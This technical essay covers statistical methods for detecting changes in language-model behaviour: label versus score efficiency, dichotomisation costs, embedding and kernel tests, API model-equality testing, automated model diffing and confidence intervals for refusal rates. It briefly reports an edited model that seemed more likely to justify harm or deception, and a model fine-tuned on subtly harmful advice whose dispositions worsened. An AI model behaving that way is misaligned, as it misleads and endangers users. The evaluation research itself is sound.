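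Now give each answer a category k. The probability of an answer is the probability of its category times the probability of that answer within the category. The logarithm therefore splits into a part for the category and a part for the answer within it. Averaging both parts gives the chain rule:

D(P‖Q) = Σₖ P(k) × ln(P(k)/Q(k)) + Σₖ P(k) × D(Pₖ‖Qₖ)

Here Pₖ and Qₖ are the two models' distributions of answers within category k. The first sum is the difference between the category rates. The second sum adds up the differences inside the categories, each weighted by how often P's answers fall in that category. Labelling keeps the first sum and discards the second. Neither sum can be negative, so two models are never easier to tell apart by their labels than by their full answers.

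The next table shows a model with three possible answers to a prompt. Two are refusals, and the evaluator labels both "refusal". Two updates each raise the refusal rate from 20% to 40%. The first doubles the probability of each type of refusal, while the second raises only the probability of kind refusals.

| | Old version | More refusals of both kinds | More kind refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
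| Curt refusal | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Kind refusal | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Compliance | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Difference between category rates | | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Difference inside categories | | 0 | 0.052 |
| Total divergence from the old version | | 0.105 | 0.157 |

When both types of refusal double, the labels contain all the information that distinguishes the new version from the old. When only the kind refusals increase, the labels contain two thirds of that information. In that case, it would typically take about 19 full answers, or about 29 labels, to make the data twenty times as probable under the new version as under the old one.

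Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient for a question if, once we know the summary, the remaining details have no bearing on the answer. Labels are sufficient for telling two versions of a model apart when the versions differ only in how often each category occurs, with the same distribution of answers inside each category. Every answer in a category is then equally strong evidence of which version produced it.

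Suppose that a model refuses whenever its first word is "Sorry" and complies whenever it is "Sure", and that an update changes only the probabilities of these two words. What the model writes after each first word stays the same, so counting refusals on a given prompt captures the whole effect of the update on that prompt. The evaluator needs the count for each prompt because the total can stay the same if refusals rise on some prompts and fall on others.

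Whether labels are enough depends on which changes are possible. Labels that record only whether a model refused would not show whether an update had made its refusals kinder.

Models A and B from the first example differ only inside a category. Both have 20% impolite answers, so the first sum is zero. The second sum is infinite because none of B's answers score 3, so a single 3 would prove that A wrote the answer. It would still be infinite if B's worst answers scored 2.9 instead of 1. The divergence measures how distinguishable two models are, regardless of how far apart their scores are, which tests based on distance do measure.

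### The cost when a whole distribution shifts

Politeness could also shift slightly in every answer. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and an update raises the mean by a small amount δ without changing the curve's shape. An evaluator would need more answers to detect this change from labels than from scores.

With n independent scores, the standard error of the mean is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. A shift of δ in the mean is therefore δ√n/σ standard errors.

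With labels, the evaluator sees only the answers that cross the threshold. Their share is roughly δ times the height of the curve at the threshold, or φ(z) × δ/σ. Here z is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. If we divide this change in the rate p by the rate's standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), square the result, and divide it by the square of δ√n/σ, then δ, σ and n cancel. This leaves the relative efficiency, the share of the information that the labels keep:

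φ(z)²/(p(1 − p))

If the threshold is in the middle of the curve, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the relative efficiency is 2/π, or 0.637. The sample must therefore be π/2, or 1.57, times as large to make up for the loss.

| Share of answers in the category | Relative efficiency of labels | Answers needed, as a multiple of scored answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
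| 10% | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 14 |

An evaluator needs about 390 scored answers from each of two model versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. If the scores are split into two categories at the middle, the evaluator needs about 620 labelled answers from each version, and if one category holds only 10% of answers, roughly 1,150. Rare categories require so many answers because nearly all the answers get the same label. If 1% of answers are rude, the other 99% could all become slightly less polite and most would keep the same label.

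This matters even to an evaluator who wants only the rate, because scores can give a more precise estimate of it. The evaluator fits a bell curve to the scores and calculates how much of it lies beyond the threshold. By the same kind of calculation, with both the mean and the standard deviation estimated from the data, simple counting needs 1.6 times as many answers to be as precise when the true rate is 10%, and 3.8 times as many when it is 1%.

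Medical statisticians have developed this idea for trials that classify each patient as a responder or a non-responder. Wason, McMenamin and Dodd (2020), in *Analysis of responder-based endpoints*, describe a method that keeps the yes-or-no outcome but uses the measurements behind it, which considerably increases the chance of detecting an effect. Kyomuhangi, Abeku and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference*, take a similar approach to maps of disease. They model the measured quantity, such as blood haemoglobin, and use the model to estimate the share of people below the cut-off.

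A bell curve may give the wrong share for the lowest scores, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose 99% of a model's answers score around 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the other 1% are insults that score 1. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the full set of scores would put the share of answers below 2 at about 1 in 66,000. Counting the answers below 2 would give the correct share, 1 in 100.

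### Three or more categories

A few more categories avoid most of the loss. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal distribution. With the best thresholds for that distribution, three categories keep about 81% of the information about the mean and five about 92%.

The same numbers appear in electrical engineering. *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion* (Max, 1960) addresses how to convert a continuous signal into a fixed number of levels with the smallest average squared error. For a normal signal with a variance of 1, the smallest possible error is 0.363 with two levels, 0.190 with three and 0.080 with five. Subtracting each from 1 gives 64%, 81% and 92%. *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* (Eubank, 1982) explains that the two problems have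 the same solution because Cox's expected loss is proportional to the variance that remains within the groups, which Max also minimised.

| Categories | Information kept with the best thresholds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 6 | 94% |
| 7 | 96% |

A judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 7 is sorting answers into seven categories, so even the "full" score in our examples loses a little information. Only experiments can show whether a judge can use seven grades consistently.

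The best three categories put 27% of answers in each outer group and 46% in the middle one. The exact thresholds matter little, since three equal groups would still keep 79% of the information about a shift in the mean. But categories are much less useful when the thresholds are close together at one end of the scale. Suppose that how far a model complies with a harmful request is a normally distributed score, and that the thresholds produce the shares that Claude 3.5 Haiku found in Larsen's answers: 80% refusals, 11% partial answers and 8% full compliance. These three categories would keep 51% of the information, while refusal and non-refusal alone would keep 49%. The middle category here adds almost nothing to the power to detect a general shift, although it may well be useful for other reasons.

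### Scores that form two clusters

On borderline requests, a model tends either to do what the user asked or to decline. There may be few answers in between, so helpfulness scores probably don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the scores start out in two clusters of equal size, with refusals centred on 2 and helpful answers on 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that an update changes only the share of answers in each cluster.

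A threshold at 4 puts 2.3% of each cluster on the wrong side. If we know the shapes of the clusters, the labels keep about 98% of the scores' information about the clusters' shares, so 2% more answers would make up for the loss. If the clusters were only two standard deviations apart, 16% of each would be on the wrong side, and the labels would keep 85% of the information. The chain rule again explains the loss. A change in the shares doesn't change the distribution of scores within each cluster, so information is lost only because the threshold assigns some answers to the wrong cluster.

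The exact threshold also matters less when it falls in a gap in the scores. Lowering it from 4 to 3.5 raises the rate from 50% to 53%. If the scores followed a single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the rate would rise to 59%.

But labels are still a poor way to detect changes within a cluster. If the helpful answers got worse and their centre dropped from 6 to 5.5, the rate would fall only from 50% to 47.8%.

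### The statisticians' case against two groups

Turning a graded measurement into two groups is called dichotomising, and statisticians have discouraged it for decades. *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives the formula for relative efficiency for correlations. If the true correlation between two normally distributed variables is 0.30, a study needs 84 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the researcher splits one variable at its mean, the study needs 133. Splitting it one standard deviation from the mean is equivalent to discarding 55% of the cases.

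Splitting both variables at their means loses about 60% of the information. An evaluator would do this by sorting users' messages and the model's replies into polite and rude, then checking whether polite messages tend to get polite replies.

Fedorov and colleagues showed in 2009 that dichotomising a normally distributed measurement loses at least 36% (1 − 2/π) of the information about its mean. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, compare a split at the median to discarding a third of the data. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, says that trials that dichotomise have to be at least 40% larger, which is less than the 57% that Fedorov's formula gives.

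Altman and Royston also point out that two people just either side of a cut-off look very different when they are very similar, as with the answers that moved from 3.9 to 4.1. They warn against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the most convincing result, because this exaggerates the effect and often produces one where none exists. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019) notes that some analysts seem to believe an "optimal" cut-off makes up for the lost information. An evaluator who chooses the minimum score for "polite" after seeing the results risks exaggerating an effect or finding a false one in the same way.

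Even if a drug benefits every patient in a trial by the same amount, only 60% might count as responders, because random measurement error can push some over the threshold and leave others below it. Senn therefore objects to concluding from a 60% responder rate that the drug works for 60% of people.

The largest collection of evidence comes from a 2026 study by Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, which covered 21,435 medical trials. Van Zwet summarises the results in his blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*. Two thirds of the trials had a yes-or-no main outcome and the rest had a numerical one. The yes-or-no trials had more participants on average, yet larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The three statisticians conclude that researchers enlarge their samples to compensate for yes-or-no outcomes,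 but not by enough.

This comparison can't separate the effect of dichotomising from other differences between the trials. Some of the yes-or-no outcomes must have been events like death, which don't come from dividing a scale. Trials that count deaths may also differ from trials that measure blood pressure in how well their treatments work.

The most common reply to the statisticians is also that some outcomes really are binary, and they largely accept it. Senn says that "cured" and "not cured" may be the only meaningful outcomes for an infection, but he is less sure about "alive" and "dead", because the time of death contains more information. In the discussion below the post, van Zwet agrees that a binary outcome sometimes makes sense. Truly binary outcomes, such as whether a basketball shot goes in, have no finer measurement to go back to, but another commenter says they are just as noisy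 as artificial ones.

Doctors often defend categories by saying that they have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. One commenter answers that a coach who has to choose runners for the Olympics doesn't replace her stopwatch with one that shows only "fast" and "slow". A developer deciding whether to release a model is in much the same position, and can make that yes-or-no decision using evidence that isn't itself yes-or-no.

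A commenter called Mathias raises a stronger objection, pointing out that the usual calculation assumes equal spread in both groups. If two groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 2, the share below −0.5 is 31% in the first group and 40% in the second. A comparison of means can't detect this difference however large the sample, but a comparison of the shares can with about 440 people per group. Van Zwet replies that whether detecting such a difference is a good thing depends on the context, and that dedicated tests exist for a change in spread.

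Much of the disagreement is about which quantity the researcher wants to know. Abugov, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?*, define the benefit of a treatment as the difference between two means and caution against dichotomising. Their caution is hard to dispute under that definition. But if the researcher wants to know how often something crosses a threshold that matters in itself, the mean is a poor substitute for the rate. The review *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* takes roughly this position, generally recommending the continuous measurement as the main scale, and categories where there is a clinical, biological or analytical reason for the threshold.

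For some data it makes sense to report both a category and a finer measurement. In trials on migraines or epileptic seizures, many patients have no attacks during the study. Van Zwet suggests that two separate processes may be involved, so researchers could compare the share of patients without attacks and then the number of attacks among the rest. An evaluator could similarly report how often a model refuses, and then how helpful or polite it is when it doesn't. By the chain rule, the only information lost is the differences among the refusals and whatever the second score leaves out.

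### Which assumptions carry over to model answers

The figure of 2/π applies to a bell curve that shifts without changing shape. This may describe politeness fairly well when a developer makes a model slightly warmer in every conversation. Even then, a polite assistant's scores probably cluster near the top of the scale, so the true figure would be somewhat different. Cohen expects real data to keep 1% to 15% more than the normal curve implies. He thinks exceptions need extreme conditions, such as step functions, which he considers uncommon in the behavioural and social sciences. Step functions may be common in language models, since a slightly more dangerous request can turn full help into a flat refusal.

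Changes in spread are also likely to matter more for models. Suppose a model's politeness scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and an update raises the standard deviation to 1.5 without changing the average. The share of answers below 3 rises from 2.3% to 9.1%. A developer who tracked only the mean would miss this fourfold increase in rude answers. A count of rude answers is much more useful than an average for detecting this kind of change.

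The calculations also assume that answers are independent, but repeated answers to the same prompt are not. Kyomuhangi and colleagues examined the simplest case, two correlated measurements, and found that the loss from dichotomising was smaller when the correlation was stronger, although noisy measurements reduced this advantage. The factor of 1.57 therefore can't simply be applied to 50 answers from one prompt.

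The argument about measurement error does apply to judges' scores. Splitting a scale in two adds a new error to the one already there, so Cohen calls it a misconception that dichotomising makes a crude score more reliable, though researchers sometimes do it for that reason. If a judge's politeness scores are noisy, turning them into "polite" and "rude" doesn't remove the noise. The argument doesn't cover asking a judge directly for a label. A judge might be better at recognising a refusal than at grading helpfulness, and we can't tell from the theory which it does better.

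Senn's warning about responders also applies to models, since a refusal rate of 60% doesn't show whether every prompt has the same chance of being refused. An evaluator can find out by sending the same prompts again, while researchers in most trials can't treat the same patient again under the same conditions.

Van Zwet and his colleagues object to dichotomising partly because it burdens more patients than necessary. This ethical argument is weaker for language models, because another thousand answers cost little and harm nobody. If a program can label the answers, a number that everyone understands is usually worth a sample 1.57 times as large. The larger sample is harder to justify when people have to read each answer or an expert has to write each prompt, and for a category that holds 1% of answers, the sample has to be 14 times as large.

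## What does measuring the distance between answers add, and what does it cost?

A politeness scale can show that two answers are four points apart in politeness, but not whether they also differ in advice, length or layout. Nobody can prepare a scale for every difference that might turn up. Methods that measure the distance between whole texts can detect changes that nobody thought to define a category for, but their results are harder to interpret and include changes that don't matter to anyone.

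### Embeddings and similarity

A text embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them, that a trained model computes from a text. Developers train the model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of how similar two embeddings a and b are is the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)/(|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

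A good embedding should put "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" very close to "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". But comparing one answer from before a change with one from after it shows little, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary anyway. We need to know whether the change made the answers differ by more than they usually do.

### Perturbation analysis, step by step

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method for this, called distribution-based perturbation analysis, that works for changes to either the prompt or the model.

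1. Sample k answers under the original condition and k under the changed one.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of original answers, and of every pair made up of one original and one changed answer. With k = 20, this gives 190 similarities within the original condition and 400 across the two.
3. Measure how much the two sets of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the result is the effect size.
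4. Pool the 2k answers, deal them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this many times.

If the change had no effect, the labels "original" and "changed" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should give an effect size much like those from the random groupings. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and c is the number that gave an effect size at least as large as the real one. If 9 of 999 shuffles gave an effect size that large, the p-value is 10/1,000 = 0.01. The method shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent.

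In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to make no difference and four other roles to change the answers. The next table gives some of the effect sizes, with an asterisk where the p-value was below 0.05. Ada, Jasper and Kalm are embedding models. The Jasper and Kalm results come from a separate comparison, which presumably also tested GPT-3.5 because its Ada figures match the GPT-3.5 figures exactly.

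| Role | GPT-4, Ada | GPT-3.5, Ada | GPT-3.5, Jasper | GPT-3.5, Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03* | 0.02* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05* | 0.02* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.23* |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.14* | 0.13* |
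| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.35* |

With Ada, the results for the two GPT models mostly fit the expectation. No medical role made a significant difference, while two of the other roles did for GPT-4 and three did for GPT-3.5. The seven smaller models mostly didn't follow this pattern. For Gemma 2 9B, three medical roles had a significant effect and none of the others did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 8B fitted the expected pattern as well as GPT-3.5 did.

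### What the effect size means

With Jasper or Kalm instead of Ada, all eight roles made a significant difference. Whether the test finds that "Act as a doctor" changes GPT-3.5's answers therefore depends on the embedding. The results may all be right, because the instruction could have a small effect that the test with Ada is too weak to detect. But an evaluator who wanted a particular verdict could get it by choosing the embedding. The order of the roles by size of effect also changes. With Jasper, the robot from the future had a smaller effect than the doctor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number measures a change in meaning.

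The measure used in step 3 also matters. When Rauba and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, all eight roles again made a significant difference.

An effect size of 0.21 also has no plain meaning. The doctor's effect was 0.21 with Ada and 0.03 with Kalm, and only the smaller number was significant. A customer who is told that refusals rose from 5% to 10% can work out what to expect, but couldn't do that from a divergence between two sets of cosine similarities.

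The computing cost is very small. Rauba and colleagues estimate that embedding the text for 50,000 comparisons costs between $2 and $13 at January 2025 prices.

### Category rates as a special case

Perturbation analysis never compares the new answers with each other, which can hide a large change. Suppose a model refuses half the time, and an update makes it refuse every time. We give two answers a similarity of 1 if they are in the same category and 0 otherwise. Two old answers match half the time, and so do an old answer and a new one, so the two sets of similarities look the same even though the refusal rate has doubled. Real embeddings would probably reveal this change, because refusals tend to resemble each other more than other answers do.

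The kernel two-sample test includes the missing comparison. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, describe its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared version is

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

X and X′ are two independent answers from the old version, Y and Y′ are two from the new one, and E is the average over all such pairs. The kernel k scores how similar two answers are, and it must meet a technical condition that keeps the total from being negative. If the versions behave identically, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. In the example above, the total is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Shuffling the answers gives a p-value, as before.

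Now let k be 1 for any two answers in the same category and 0 otherwise. If a share p_c of the old answers and a share q_c of the new ones fall in category c, two old answers are both in c with probability p_c², two new ones with probability q_c², and one of each with probability p_c × q_c. Adding up over the categories gives

MMD² = Σ (p_c² + q_c² − 2p_c q_c) = Σ (p_c − q_c)²

The squared distance between two sets of category rates is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding rates. If refusals rise from 20% to 30% and compliance falls from 80% to 70%, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

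Comparing category rates is therefore a way of comparing distances, where answers in the same category are zero distance apart and answers in any two different categories are equally far apart. If 10% of answers move from refusal to partial compliance, the result is 0.02, the same as if they moved all the way to full compliance. An evaluator who thinks these moves should count differently can keep the categories and change the kernel, k. If k is 0.5 between partial compliance and each of the other two categories, the result is 0.01 for the move to partial compliance and still 0.02 for the move to full compliance.

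A kernel can also distinguish answers too finely. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) considers one that equals 1 only if two answers are identical word for word. With enough answers, it would detect any difference. But long answers are hardly ever identical, so a sample of realistic size may contain no matches.

### Two updates

Suppose a model refuses 20% of medical questions and answers the rest by advising people to see a doctor. After an update, it still refuses 20% but answers the rest by recommending supplements. The refusal rates are equal, so the category statistic is zero however many answers we collect. In terms of the chain rule, the whole difference lies within the compliance category.

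Suppose also that the average similarity is 0.9 between two answers of the same kind, 0.7 between the two kinds of advice, and 0.3 between a refusal and either kind of advice. The average similarity of two answers from the same version is then

0.04 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.708

The average across versions is 0.580, because the middle term becomes 0.64 × 0.7. This gives an MMD² of 2 × 0.708 − 2 × 0.580 = 0.256, which a modest sample could distinguish from zero. A category for answers that recommend supplements would also detect the difference, but only if someone had thought to include it.

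Suppose an update raises the refusal rate from 5% to 10% and changes nothing else. With about 430 answers from each version, an evaluator comparing refusal rates has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Another evaluator uses embeddings that record 100 independent features of each answer. One is whether the answer is a refusal, and the other 99 are features such as length, layout and choice of examples. If all the features vary equally from answer to answer, a test based on the squared distance between the average embeddings has only about a 14% chance of detecting the rise with the same number of answers, because it adds up chance differences in all 100 features. It would need about 2,200 answers from each version, five times as many, to reach 80%.

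The label is the better tool here because it leaves out everything that hasn't changed. With only 10 features instead of 100, the distance test would have a 42% chance of detecting the change. It would also do better if refusal set answers further apart than the average feature does, which seems likely for curt refusals and less so for gentle ones. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed that such tests become weaker as the number of dimensions grows, provided the difference doesn't become easier to detect at the same time.

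### Which model is behind an API?

Many companies sell access to the same open model, and a customer can't see whether a company has swapped it for a cheaper one or quantized it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to save money. The kernel statistic became popular for language models as a way to detect such changes, a task that Gao and colleagues named model equality testing in 2024. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, meaning that in a typical case it detected the change about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave different distributions of answers from the weights that Meta had released.

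Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, probably because the copies ran on different software.

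Newer methods need fewer answers or less computation. In the rank-based uniformity test, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, an auditor takes one answer per prompt from the service and checks how it ranks against about 100 from a local copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) needs no local answers and scores the service's answers directly under the claimed model. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets the temperature to its minimum and uses prompts for which several tokens tie for the highest probability. A token that only one version ever produces then reveals a change. This method detects changes efficiently, but it doesn't show whether the model has become ruder or refuses more.

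### Changes that don't matter

A sensitive test can also flag harmless changes. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) left five open models unaltered but gave each one three different system prompts: a single space, one short sentence, and a customer-service text of about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test classified the model as different in 10 of the 15 cases, including three of the five with the single-space prompt. The rank-based test did so in 8 cases, and a kernel test on embeddings did so in 3.

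Wang and colleagues' own test did so in only one case (7%). They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and record which one it picks. They do this 50 times for each of 20 tasks and compare the choices using the same-category kernel described above. The test therefore compares category rates, and it lost no power by doing so, since it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, as did both text-based tests. However, a dishonest provider could evade it by using the genuine model for about half of the requests.

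These were false alarms only because the question was whether the model was the same. The distribution of answers had changed, and a customer who cares about the answers might want to know that a provider has added a hidden prompt. Five models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rates precisely.

Rewording a prompt causes the same problem. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician RA Fisher was great, allowing only "yes" or "no". With 168,700 answers to each wording, the share of "yes" was 87.0% for "RA Fisher" and 94.8% for "R.A. Fisher". The paper is inconsistent about whether the second question also said "a great man", so the dots may not be the only difference. About 210 answers to each wording would usually be enough to detect this gap. "Yes" and "no" are categories, so the example shows that category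 rates have this problem too.

Their solution is a composite null hypothesis, which means testing against a whole set of prompts instead of one. The user lists wordings that ought to be equivalent, such as "Professor Ronald Fisher worked as a statistician". The test estimates the share of "yes" for a sample of these and for the new prompt, and reports a difference only if the new prompt is further than some margin from even the closest of them:

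T = min |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|

Here p̂ⱼ is the estimated share for the j-th equivalent wording and p̂′ is the share for the new prompt. In one run, the test used 26 wordings and a margin of 8.5 percentage points. It rarely flagged "R.A." but could detect a change from "statistician" to "geneticist", and could detect a change to "eugenicist" more easily.

Acharyya and colleagues needed a budget of two million answers to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%, although their simulations suggest that the guarantee is very conservative. They generated about 24 million one-word answers for the whole experiment, which took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost about $200. Long answers would cost far more. The result also depends on which wordings the user treats as equivalent, and a longer list of equivalent wordings makes real changes harder to detect.

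Another way to ignore small changes is to measure how far a single behaviour has shifted and set a tolerance. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) score each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. They report a shift only if the distance between the old and new distributions of scores exceeds the tolerance. They set one tolerance by measuring the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings.

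In their test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new batch of answers that the scores have shifted, using a small neural network trained on the earlier batches. If the true shift is within the tolerance, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can check after every batch and stop as soon as the gambler has $20. When Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks that weren't meant to affect toxicity, the test with this tolerance detected a shift every time, using up to 4,000 answers. The model trained on a set that included describing code and detecting stereotypes became more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately trained to refuse less.

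This approach is easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings because the evaluator knows which behaviour changed. But someone has to choose the behaviour first, so it would miss the switch from doctors to supplements unless the score happened to reflect it.

### Putting a name to the change

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for discovering which behaviour changed. The method groups prompts by topic and collects answers from both models. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and suggests in words how the models differ, for example that one more often leaves its answers incomplete.

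They then test each proposal on answers to other prompts. A second language model is given the proposal and one answer, but is not told which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other. The proposal passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance. Because some of the many proposals would pass by luck, they apply a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass to 5%.

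To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without those instructions. In all four runs for every persona, at least one proposal identified the persona, even though the researchers had left out the prompts written for it. On average, the proposals from 65% of the prompt groups identified the persona.

They also applied it to three real modifications. One changed 10 facts stored in Llama 3 8B. A standard test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word, showed almost no change, but 41 of 135 proposals passed on the same prompts. The edited model tended to make unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also seemed more likely to justify harm or deception. For a model trained to forget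 Harry Potter, none of the 135 proposals passed, which suggests that the method doesn't simply report spurious differences. On prompts about people and other named subjects, about 10 of 50 passed, and this model gave vaguer and less accurate answers.

Each proposal costs about $0.09 to generate and test, so the 200 proposals for one modification cost about $18. A proposal that passes may still be wrong in some details, because it may combine several differences, only some of which help to tell the models apart. The method also depends on the prompts and can miss rare failures.

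Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used similar methods to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One proposed difference was that the preview version used more tables. They then counted the tables directly and found them in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. Once someone has named a difference, they can treat it as a category and report a rate that anyone can understand.

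Comparing answers cannot reveal a change that doesn't show in them. Kempf and colleagues tried two methods on a model whose developers had trained it to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method detected the assumption, because it rarely affected the model's answers to their prompts.

In a similar case, changing the test condition revealed a difference that a finer measurement had missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, neither labels (aligned or misaligned) nor grades on a seven-point scale distinguished the model's answers to questions about its conduct from those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan asked again with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened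 steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

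## How precise is a category rate for a given number of answers?

In the simplest case, the chance error in a category rate depends only on the true rate and the number of answers. This case assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from all the prompts of interest, the model answers each one once, and every label is right.

### Margins of error

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, so the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The next table gives the margin in percentage points.

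| Answers | Margin at a rate of 50% | Margin at 10% | Margin at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 | ± 5.9 | ± 2.7 |
| 400 | ± 4.9 | ± 2.9 | ± 1.4 |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 | ± 1.9 | ± 0.9 |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.6 | ± 0.3 |

The margin is largest at 50%, so an evaluator who has no idea what the rate will be can plan with that column.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many answers, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, the number of answers. Chance errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of n, and calculating the rate divides that total by n. At a rate of 50%, going from 100 answers to 400 cuts the margin by 4.9 points, while going from 10,000 to 40,000 cuts it by half a point.

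The precision needed depends on the decision. Suppose a developer will release a model if it refuses fewer than 5% of safe requests. If 8 of 400 answers are refusals, the rate is 2% and the interval ends well below 5%, so more answers would almost certainly not change the decision. If the observed rate were 4.5%, the developer would need about 6,600 answers to bring the margin below half a point. With that many answers, other errors would probably matter more, such as the 6.6-point gap between Larsen's two judges.

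### Small samples and rates near zero

If a model refuses 2 of 50 prompts, the simple formula gives 4% ± 5.4 points, an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, even though a refusal rate can't be negative. If the model refuses none of the 50, the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. A model with a true refusal rate of 2% has a 36% chance of refusing none of 50 prompts, so the interval would miss the true rate at least 36% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

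The trouble is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. When that rate happens to be too low, the standard error is too small as well. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed an interval that avoids this. It contains every true rate θ for which the observed rate p̂ is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ instead of p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

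(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 2 refusals in 50 answers, this is (0.0784 ± 0.0665)/1.0768, or 1.1% to 13.5%.

A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about the refusal rate before the test, here that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After s refusals in n answers, the probability of each rate θ is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s. In the example it is Beta(3, 49). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval from 1.2% to 13.5%. Someone who accepts the starting assumption can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this range. For the Wilson interval, 95% instead means that about 95% of intervals calculated by the Wilson method contain the true rate.

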